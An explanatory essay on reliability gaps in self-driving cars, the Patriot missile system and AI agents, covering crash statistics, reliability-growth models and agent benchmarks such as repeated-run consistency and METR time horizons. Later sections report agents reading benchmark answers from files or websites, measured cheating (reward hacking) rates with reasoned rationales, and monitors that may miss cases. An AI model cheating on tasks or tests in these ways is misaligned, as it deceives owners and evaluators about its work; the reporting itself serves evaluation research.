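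The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, but METRO Magazine reports that this was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, which left the employee as the only backup. The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The crash is an example of a competence gap, since the car could drive through a city but could not cope with a fairly ordinary surprise, and Uber had removed a safeguard that did not depend on its own software.

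Cruise, owned by General Motors, went further and removed the human driver. On 2 October 2023, another vehicle in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too. The robotaxi then tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the findings of Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise had hired. The car's software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own location, so it moved on instead of making an emergency stop.

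Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions because it clears the lane. A system could therefore handle nearly every test collision well and still do something terrible in this one.

Most public knowledge of the case comes from investigations that Cruise commissioned, including the two reports that Koopman (2024) used to study the crash. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm behind the main report also had General Motors as a client, and that the report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one reason was that the regulator found the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

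### A peak, or different companies?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now dominates the robotaxi business and reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Cruise and Waymo were both running driverless cars in San Francisco in 2023, so the date can't explain the difference between them, even though the sequence of a death in 2018, a serious injury in 2023 and Waymo's good record in 2026 looks like danger falling after a peak.

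In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 38 driverless Cruise crashes and 16 driverless Waymo crashes in 2023 that were, or might have been, serious enough to report to the police. They could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because only Waymo published enough mileage data. Among driverless crashes of this kind from 2021 to 2024, they judged the company's car to be at least possibly the main cause in 22% of Cruise's crashes and 16% of Waymo's. These percentages represent nine Cruise crashes and ten Waymo crashes, so they are weak evidence of which company's cars drove better.

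Cruise may have been at an earlier stage than Waymo and might have improved if it had continued, but its record ends too soon to tell. Many other companies have left too. According to the California Assembly, 36 companies hold permits to test self-driving cars with a driver in the state, down from a high of 58. When a company with a bad record closes, the industry average improves even if no company's cars get safer. Following one company over time is therefore a better way to look for a peak in danger, and only Waymo has a long enough record.

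### Waymo's crash rate

Companies have to report even trivial contact between a driverless car and anything else, whereas people leave many of their own crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the descriptions of 736 crashes and asking whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 22% of them, including the doubtful cases. Their comparison for Waymo covers driverless travel on ordinary streets:

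| Year | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | 3.05 | 4.42 |
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 3.81 |
| 2023 | 16 | 1.75 | 4.09 |
| 2024 | 47 | 1.18 | 4.02 |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% below the human rate. It was also lower in every year, although the figures for the first two years are based on a single crash. So there is no sign of a period when Waymo's driverless cars were worse than people. But Waymo had already spent years testing the cars with human drivers in them, and it was cautious about where it removed the drivers.

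Waymo's crash rate fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, a drop that chance could easily explain. Its number of crashes still nearly tripled, because its driverless mileage rose more than fourfold, from about 9 million to 40 million. In Los Angeles in 2025, accidents involving Waymo cars also tripled while the crash rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

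More recent figures come from Waymo itself. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider Only Crash Data*, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles, to October 2023. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles and the rate was 0.67. The apparent rise means little, because the first figure rests on only three crashes. Waymo's published totals imply about 25 injury crashes in 51 million miles from April to June 2026, or 0.5 per million.

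Total injuries in Waymo crashes have not peaked, because the company's mileage has grown much faster than its crash rate has fallen. But Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same 271 million miles, compared with about 180 for its cars. If people would otherwise have driven those miles, Waymo's growth has prevented hundreds of injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues point out that the benefit would shrink or even reverse if robotaxis put more traffic on the roads.

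The size of the advantage also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo increases the police figures to allow for unreported injuries, and it gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous. Teoh and colleagues used unadjusted police reports for the whole urban area. Waymo's rate in the city, 0.67, is 90% below its own human baseline but only 47% below that of Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, but the true advantage could lie anywhere between 47% and 90%.

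Some of Waymo's advantage comes from factors other than good driving. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept in their analysis had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. The cities where Waymo operates also get no appreciable snow.

Deaths are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's cars are as safe as human drivers. RAND calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches human drivers. Waymo's mileage is close to that, but federal reports already include one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo, falling into the road and being hit by another car, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). With one death, RAND's method would require about 435 million miles, whoever was at fault.

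### New roads and new software

Both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo has had the most trouble. It began running robotaxis on California freeways in November 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes six cars that drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, and seven more that drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up in a construction zone and that he thought he was going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

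Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software on 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on 25 June. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard". The 11 incidents are evidence of danger, although none caused a collision or an injury.

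This resembles the new peak in crash risk among young Queensland drivers when their restrictions were relaxed. Waymo's cars had driven hundreds of millions of miles on ordinary streets, but the company learned little from this about how they would behave around freeway cones. Operators usually start with the easier conditions, so a good early record partly reflects their choice of roads. California matched its response to the problem by withdrawing permission for freeways and leaving the cars on the streets, where their record was good.

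New software can make a system less reliable than it was before. In August 2025, Waymo changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software had wrongly determined that the cars were in the bus's way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and had installed a fix in every car by 17 November. A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, as The Straits Times reports in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Most of the violations under investigation happened after the fix.

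Waymo's cars can have a low average crash rate and still have a serious fault that appears only around school buses, so the crash rate alone doesn't rule out such faults. The recalls alone don't show that the cars are getting worse.

### The Patriot missile system

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles at incoming aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March it destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew, and on 2 April it shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Between these incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

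The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The classification criteria were broad enough to fit an aircraft coming in to land. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and no link to the wider network, through which they could have identified the aircraft.

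A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, or a success rate of 99.995%. That would meet many standards for unsupervised work, although many of those flights never came near a Patriot battery. But two of the 11 targets Patriot fired at, counting the nine missiles and the two shootdowns, were friendly, or 18%. Because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very low chance of misclassifying each aircraft could make a large share of the apparent threats false.

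John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since its early years and studied these incidents for the Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) and earlier papers, he argued that operational tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not fix this properly in later software or make sure that crews learned about it. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. They formally had control, but lacked both the training and the information to overrule it well.

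This case fits the definition of a competence gap better than any of the driving cases, because the Army gave the system authority even though its own tests had revealed the weakness. Hawley's account also suggests that having a person approve each shot would not have been enough, because crews would have needed to know when the classifications were likely to be wrong.

Reducing the system's authority also carries risks. In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile because a small timing error had built up over about 100 hours of continuous running. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers. A crew that hesitates over every target will spare more friendly aircraft but may let a missile through.

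The Patriot case is good evidence that a competence gap can kill people, but only weak evidence about when the risk is greatest. It doesn't show that Patriot was at its most dangerous in 2003. The system had been in service for nearly two decades by then, but had rarely operated around many friendly aircraft, so there is no comparable earlier rate of friendly fire. The Army also changed its procedures afterwards.

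### How new machines become reliable

Engineers call the improvement of a machine in use *reliability growth*. The machine fails, someone finds the fault and fixes it, and failures become rarer. In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that several very different products, including jet engines and generators, improved in much the same way. If *T* is the total number of hours a type of machine has run, its average failure rate so far is roughly

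*K* × *T*^(−*α*)

Here *K* is a constant that depends on the machine, and *α* measures how quickly people find and remove faults. Values of *α* between about 0.3 and 0.5 are common. The crash rates of new drivers in North Carolina followed a curve of the same shape, with an exponent of 0.273.

Multiplying the average rate by *T* gives the total number of failures so far, *K* × *T*^(1−*α*). With *α* at 0.4, doubling the total running time cuts the average failure rate by 24% but raises the total number of failures by 52%. In this invented example, *K* is 1 and use doubles every year until the fourth year, then stays the same:

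| Year | Hours run | Failures | Failures per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 2 | 200 | 15 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 400 | 20 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 800 | 30 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 800 | 24 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 800 | 20 | 2.5 |

The machine gets more reliable every year, but failures peak in the fourth year, when its use stops growing. If use had levelled off in the second year, failures would have peaked earlier, when the machine was less reliable. In this model, the peak depends on how fast owners expand a machine's use, so no particular level of competence is the most dangerous. Waymo is still expanding the use of its cars.

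The European rocket Ariane 5 failed completely or partly on four of its first 14 flights, between 1996 and 2002, and on only one of the remaining 103. Most of the harm came at the beginning because use hardly grew: the rocket flew only a handful of times a year throughout.

The first flight failed because of software that had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4. Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed faster, which produced a number too large for the space the programmers had given it. The backup computer was running the same software and also shut down, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. It was carrying four scientific satellites, so its owners had trusted it with valuable cargo before it had ever flown. The fourth failure came on the first flight of a more powerful version, where a change had again brought new faults.

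Reliability curves that show steady improvement come mostly from machines that people thought worth fixing. Ariane 5 stayed in use long enough to become reliable, but the Soviet government cancelled its N1 moon rocket after all four flights failed between 1969 and 1972.

Air travel is the best example of a peak in total harm. According to the Aviation Safety Network, more than 2,000 people died in airliner accidents in 1972 and fewer than 300 in 2019, when airlines carried over ten times as many passengers. Deaths rose as flying spread, then fell while it kept spreading, as the claim about a dangerous middle predicts. But the peak came decades after airlines began carrying passengers, so anyone judging the trend in the 1960s would have seen only a rise.

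Better machines were only part of the reason deaths fell. In the 1970s, US regulators began requiring airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and they later required equipment that helps pilots avoid other aircraft. Airlines also changed how they trained crews to work together. Much of this followed particular accidents, so the fall in deaths was partly a response to earlier harm, and there is no record of what would have happened without that response.

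The same difficulty is about to arise with robotaxis. California has adopted stricter permit requirements, new standards for the staff who assist cars remotely, and broader data reporting, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. If injuries per mile fall over the next few years, it will be hard to tell how much of the drop is due to Waymo's software and how much to the rules.

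## Testing AI agents by running the same task many times

AI agents are too new to have accident records like those of airliners, but they are easier to test in one respect. Unlike a pilot, an agent can repeat exactly the same job with no memory of its earlier attempts, so a tester can count how often the result changes.

Most tests of agents run each task once and report the average success rate. Running each task several times gives two more figures. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

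pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries (pass@5), but only a 59% chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5). A high pass@5 is enough for a programmer who can try five drafts and keep one that works, but a company that leaves an agent to work alone needs a high pass^k, where *k* is the number of times the agent will do the job. If the database agent gets each deletion right 90% of the time, its chance of getting through a year's 73 deletions without an error is about 0.05%, compared with 93% if it gets each one right 99.9% of the time.

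### How to score reliability

Rabanser and colleagues used repeated runs to build twelve measures of reliability, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The final version of their study, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Their main measure of consistency is *outcome consistency*. If *p̂* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, the task scores (2*p̂* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Here is how some invented agents would do over a very large number of runs:

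| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at every task 90% of the time | 90% | 99.999% | 59% | 0.64 |
| Succeeds at every task 80% of the time | 80% | 99.97% | 33% | 0.36 |
| Always succeeds at four tasks in five, always fails the fifth | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Succeeds at every task half the time | 50% | 97% | 3% | 0 |
| Always fails | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

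The score depends only on whether the runs agree, so the agent that always fails gets a perfect score. Despite this seemingly perverse result, the rule is useful because it distinguishes between the two agents that succeed 80% of the time. Only one of them fails at tasks that its owner can identify and stop assigning to it.

With only five runs per task, the score is too high by an average of 4*p*(1 − *p*)/5, where *p* is the agent's chance of success on the task. An agent that succeeds half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes agree by chance.

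The researchers also measure whether an agent works in the same way each time. One score compares the mix of actions in different runs, and another compares their order. Suppose the database agent reads the table list, makes a backup and deletes a table on one run, but makes the backup before reading the list on the next. The mix is identical, so it scores 1. Turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so the order scores 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A third score falls as the cost varies more between runs. If the cost typically differs from its average by 20%, this score is about 0.82.

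Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers cause faults in the agent's tools, change the format of its data, and reword its instructions. If rewording lowers accuracy from 80% to 68%, the agent scores 0.85.

To measure predictability, they ask the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded. *Calibration* is how closely this confidence matches the agent's actual success rate, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds at 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so random ratings would score 0.5. An agent that rates every task at 80% and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which tasks to check.

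The predictability score combines the two. It is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the agent's stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A failure has a squared error of 0.81 if the agent was 90% confident, but only 0.09 if it was 30% confident. The agent gives its rating at the end, so a low rating would come too late to save a wrongly deleted table unless the agent had been working on a copy.

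The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judges each violation, and the researchers then give the violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The worst violation therefore counts only four times as much as a minor one, whereas in the database case a wrongly deleted table costs 100,000 times as much as a botched index. The score can help a buyer compare two agents, but it can't replace severity in the formula for expected harm.

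Overall reliability is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness.

### What the agents had to do

Rabanser and colleagues used two existing tests. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, working with files and reasoning through several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline and handles bookings, cancellations and refunds for a simulated customer. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26.

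Each agent did every task five times. The researchers set the randomness of the model's output to zero where the model allowed it. The results still varied, because of things like rounding differences on busy servers. Agents in ordinary use often run with more randomness, so the scores may be too high.

GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways, adding typos and abbreviations like those of real users. To test how agents cope with faults, the researchers made one tool call in five go wrong, for example by timing out. This test is milder than the one-in-five rate suggests, because each fault was followed by up to three retries, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about one fault in ten, or 2% of all calls, remained after the retries.

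Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, also describes two corrections to the preprint. The first changed the formula for outcome consistency, which had given a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so four successes out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. The second blocked agents' access to the answers to GAIA. The answers had been in a folder the agent could read, some file names revealed which test it was taking, and copies of the answers were online. In many cases the agent went straight to a website that had them. The researchers also fixed a bug that made the agent fail every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet file, so some of the old scores had been too low.

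### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

In the corrected results, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. These are five of the 15 agents:

| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
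| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The models added for the final version, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones. But on GAIA, those two were no more reliable than their predecessors. Reliability improved somewhat on τ-bench, perhaps because a customer-service agent has fewer ways to do its work than an agent searching the web.

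Outcome consistency scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. The agent with 80.0% accuracy scored 0.85, which means that between 16% and 23% of its tasks had mixed results over the five runs. Given its accuracy, it must have succeeded on all five runs in 61% to 75% of tasks. For an owner who wants a job done correctly every day, that range matters more than the 80%.

Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action in a different order on each run, which makes them harder to audit even when they succeed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways, so its approach varies more between runs.

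Nearly all the agents coped well with faulty tools and reformatted data. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may run a very different search. On τ-bench, rewording had little effect on most of the leading models.

Calibration has clearly improved, particularly in Claude models, but discrimination has improved only on τ-bench and has stagnated or worsened on GAIA. A newer agent's confidence may roughly match how often it succeeds overall without separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The most accurate of the 15 agents scored 0.54 for discrimination, which is barely better than guessing and tied for the lowest score.

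The predictability scores also look less impressive against a simple benchmark, in which an agent ignores the details of every task and always states its own average success rate as its confidence. An agent with 80% accuracy would score 0.84 this way, but the tested agent with 80.0% accuracy scored 0.81. Assuming the published figures weight the two tests in the same way throughout, 12 of the 15 agents scored lower than they would have with this method. An agent's average success rate isn't available before the test, but its owner could work it out from past jobs and use it instead of the agent's stated confidence.

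Recent models break rules less often. The most common violation on τ-bench was getting an amount of money wrong, such as an incorrect refund. One agent with 79.0% accuracy broke a rule in 6% of tasks, compared with 33% for the least accurate agent, but its violations were nearly as severe on average (0.53 versus 0.60). This comparison covers only two agents and relies on an AI model as the judge, but it is a reason not to assume that failures become milder as they become rarer.

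### Does reliability really lag?

The 63-point range in accuracy and the 0.18 range in reliability aren't comparable, because they are measured on different scales. An agent that did nothing and always reported zero confidence would score 1 for both consistency and predictability, while its robustness would be undefined (zero divided by zero). The two scales therefore have different baselines, and nobody can say how many points of accuracy correspond to 0.1 of reliability.

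Reliability appears to lag less behind accuracy when both are measured by their shortfall from a perfect score. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the share of failed tasks drops from 83% to 20%, a cut of about three-quarters. The shortfall in reliability drops from 0.31 to 0.15, a cut of about half. Reliability still improves less than accuracy on this measure, but it no longer appears flat.

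The least accurate agent already scored 0.92 on robustness, so this third of the overall score had little room to improve. Predictability accounts for about 77% of the gap between the top and bottom of the reliability ranking, and robustness for 4%.

Adding safety to the average, with the same weight as the other three dimensions, would not change the results much. The range would be 0.71 to 0.90. Keeping safety separate makes sense because an average can hide a rare disaster, but the severity weights partly hide such disasters anyway.

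In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that reliability is redundant because a capable enough model will also be reliable. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but today's agents are far from that accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep making the tests harder.

That is a convincing argument for measuring reliability, but a weaker one for treating these measures as independent of accuracy. If an agent's average accuracy is *a*, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.96 at 99%. So if accuracy keeps rising, consistency must eventually rise too, whether or not developers work on it.

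The results fit this. Outcome consistency was lowest, at 0.55, for an agent with 50.3% accuracy. The four most accurate agents scored between 0.81 and 0.87, and the least accurate scored 0.80 because it failed so regularly. In this one respect, agents of middling ability are the hardest to predict. The pattern doesn't hold when task difficulty varies instead. For most agents, consistency rose or fell steadily from GAIA's easy tasks to its hard ones, although the researchers had thought that results might be most erratic on the medium tasks.

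Another objection in the appendix is that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is a poor one, and an agent that always follows the same steps may adapt badly to surprises. The reply is that users can change the weights or leave out measures that don't suit them. This is sensible, but it means the overall score has no special authority. A company with a database should probably ignore the order of the agent's actions, within reason, and pay close attention to outcome consistency.

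Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say that this definition can't yet be applied to AI agents, because there is no agreed definition of a failure and the range of tasks and conditions isn't fixed. They call their measures a first step and point out that software engineers also counted defects before they had a theory of them. A single company can still estimate the probability for one job, such as deletion, because it knows what counts as a wrong deletion and roughly how many deletions the agent will make.

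The tests are also small. Each of the 26 τ-bench tasks is worth nearly four percentage points. Even if an agent succeeded in all 130 runs, the rule of three would exclude only failure rates above about 2%, and that assumes repeated runs of the same task are independent. If the repeats added no information, the bound would be about 12%. So the study can show that agents are erratic, but it couldn't show that one had reached 99.9% reliability. Its newest model dates from May 2026, and the lag may have changed since.

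It is also unclear whether a better score means fewer accidents. The researchers argue that their measures could have given warning of real incidents. Rewording the instruction not to delete the database, for instance, might have revealed whether Replit's agent would always obey it. But the researchers matched their measures to the incidents afterwards, without testing the agents involved. A stronger test would be to score agents first and then count what went wrong in use.

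### Are the errors random or systematic?

If an agent fails a job, should its owner simply try again? That works when the failure was bad luck, but not when the agent fails the same way every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of AI models' error is random and how much is systematic. They split it as follows:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. On a multiple-choice question, a model that always picks the same wrong option has high bias, while one that picks a different option each time has high variance. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

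On a single pass/fail test with success rate *p*, the total error is 1 − *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the share of error that is random is *p*. This share is 90% for an agent that passes 90% of the time and 10% for one that passes 10% of the time, but both have an outcome consistency of 0.64 because their results vary equally. A large random share can therefore mean that an agent usually passes.

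The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, generally with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how the model would behave in situations relevant to AI safety. Errors were more random on tasks where a model reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Because longer tasks tend to be harder, the researchers also compared different attempts at the same task. Errors were more random in attempts with more reasoning or more actions than usual, although these attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones. This doesn't prove that length causes the randomness, because a model that has lost track of the task may both take longer and answer erratically. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made most models' errors slightly less random. Even so, an owner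 could treat an unusually long run as a warning sign.

The effect of model size was mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became less random, while their errors on the hardest became more random, though that trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors overall. In a simplified experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their ability to aim for the right point improved faster than their ability to follow a steady path to it.

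Combining answers from repeated runs reduces random errors. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, and bias stayed the same. Majority voting works similarly. If an agent chooses the right table 90% of the time and its choices are independent, the majority of five choices will be right 99.1% of the time. But if it is right only 10% of the time, the majority will be right 0.9% of the time, so voting makes a systematic error worse.

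Hägele and colleagues note that voting is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it can't undo one attempt before making the next. The company could avoid this problem by having the agent propose each deletion five times and carrying out only the choice with the most votes. That would cost five times as much, and it wouldn't help if the agent were misled by the same table name every time.

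They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This supports the view that competence failures have their own causes. But their main tests had clear right answers, and they did not think the models had been trained towards seriously wrong goals for those tasks. They expect most of the error to be systematic when developers reward the wrong thing in training.

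Whether an agent's errors are systematic or random does not show whether it is misaligned. An agent that always mistakes the live database for a test copy makes a systematic error while trying to do exactly what its owner wants. An agent that deliberately cheated on one run in 25 would have errors that look random, because "random" here means only that the result changes from run to run.

### Agents that cheat

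In December 2026 the AI safety startup Gray Swan published a comparison of how often agents cheat, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that cheating rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time.

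TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the cheating rate should be very close to zero, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. Suppose one in 100 of the database agent's 7,300 jobs a year offers such a chance, perhaps to record a failed backup as complete. At the lowest rate, the agent would cheat about once every two years. At 4.1% it would cheat three times a year, and at 62.8% about 46 times. A single false backup record could make a mistaken deletion permanent.

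An average rate doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A rate of 4.1% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in all 25 scenarios, or nearly every time in one and hardly ever in the rest. An owner could guard against cheating in one known situation much more easily than against cheating that might happen anywhere.

Some of the most capable models cheat least, which is evidence against the idea that risk must rise with ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also studied cheating, which it defines as going outside the permitted scope of a test or breaking its rules. It treats its rates as minimums because the AI monitor that reviews the runs may miss some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays the same, since a more capable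 model could find methods that are harder to detect and do more harm.

Much of this cheating is reasoned rather than accidental. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding that in 72% of episodes the model wrote out a rationale, often presenting the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. A model that knows it is breaking the rules is closer to misalignment than to an honest mistake. The case is less clear if the model has convinced itself that the shortcut is allowed, as it was with the Claude models that broke into real computers.

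Cheating also distorts the measurement of reliability, because a test that checks only the final result counts a successful cheat as a success. The agents that looked up GAIA's answers online are an example of what NIST calls solution contamination, in which an agent uses information that the test's designers did not mean it to have. More runs would not have exposed the problem, because an agent that found the right answer online in all five runs would have had perfect outcome consistency and a pass^5 of 100%.

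## Measuring the gap by length of task

Running an agent repeatedly shows how erratic it is on one set of tasks, but the result depends on how hard those tasks are. An agent that always succeeds at five-minute tasks may fail most tasks that would take a person a day. METR therefore places tasks on a single scale, the time a skilled person needs to do them. It then estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time and the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The gap between the two lengths is a rough measure of how far reliability lags behind capability.

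### How METR finds a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can grade. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses experts' time estimates instead. Each AI agent attempts each task six times.

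Success generally falls as tasks get longer. METR fits a smooth curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*₅₀)^*β*)

Here *β* measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *T*₅₀ is the 50% *time horizon*, the task length *t* at which that chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

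OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. An owner who wanted the model to succeed at four jobs in five, instead of half, had to give it jobs less than a fifth as long. Kwa and colleagues found a similar fivefold difference across models in the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They also found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the 80% horizon had grown at a similar pace.

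A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's tasks need no background knowledge of a project, so METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't cover everything an experienced employee does in two hours.

### The longest horizons

Horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5, though unevenly:

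| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | 4 h | 25% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than twice GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. We would expect this pattern if capability arrived before reliability. A few months later, however, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about nine times as long as Opus 4.5's, while its 50% horizon was only about three times as long.

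Either jump could be partly noise. METR also changed its set of tasks and corrected a mistake in its calculations during this period, so the older and newer values are not perfectly comparable. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new tasks, most results fell within the old margins of error.

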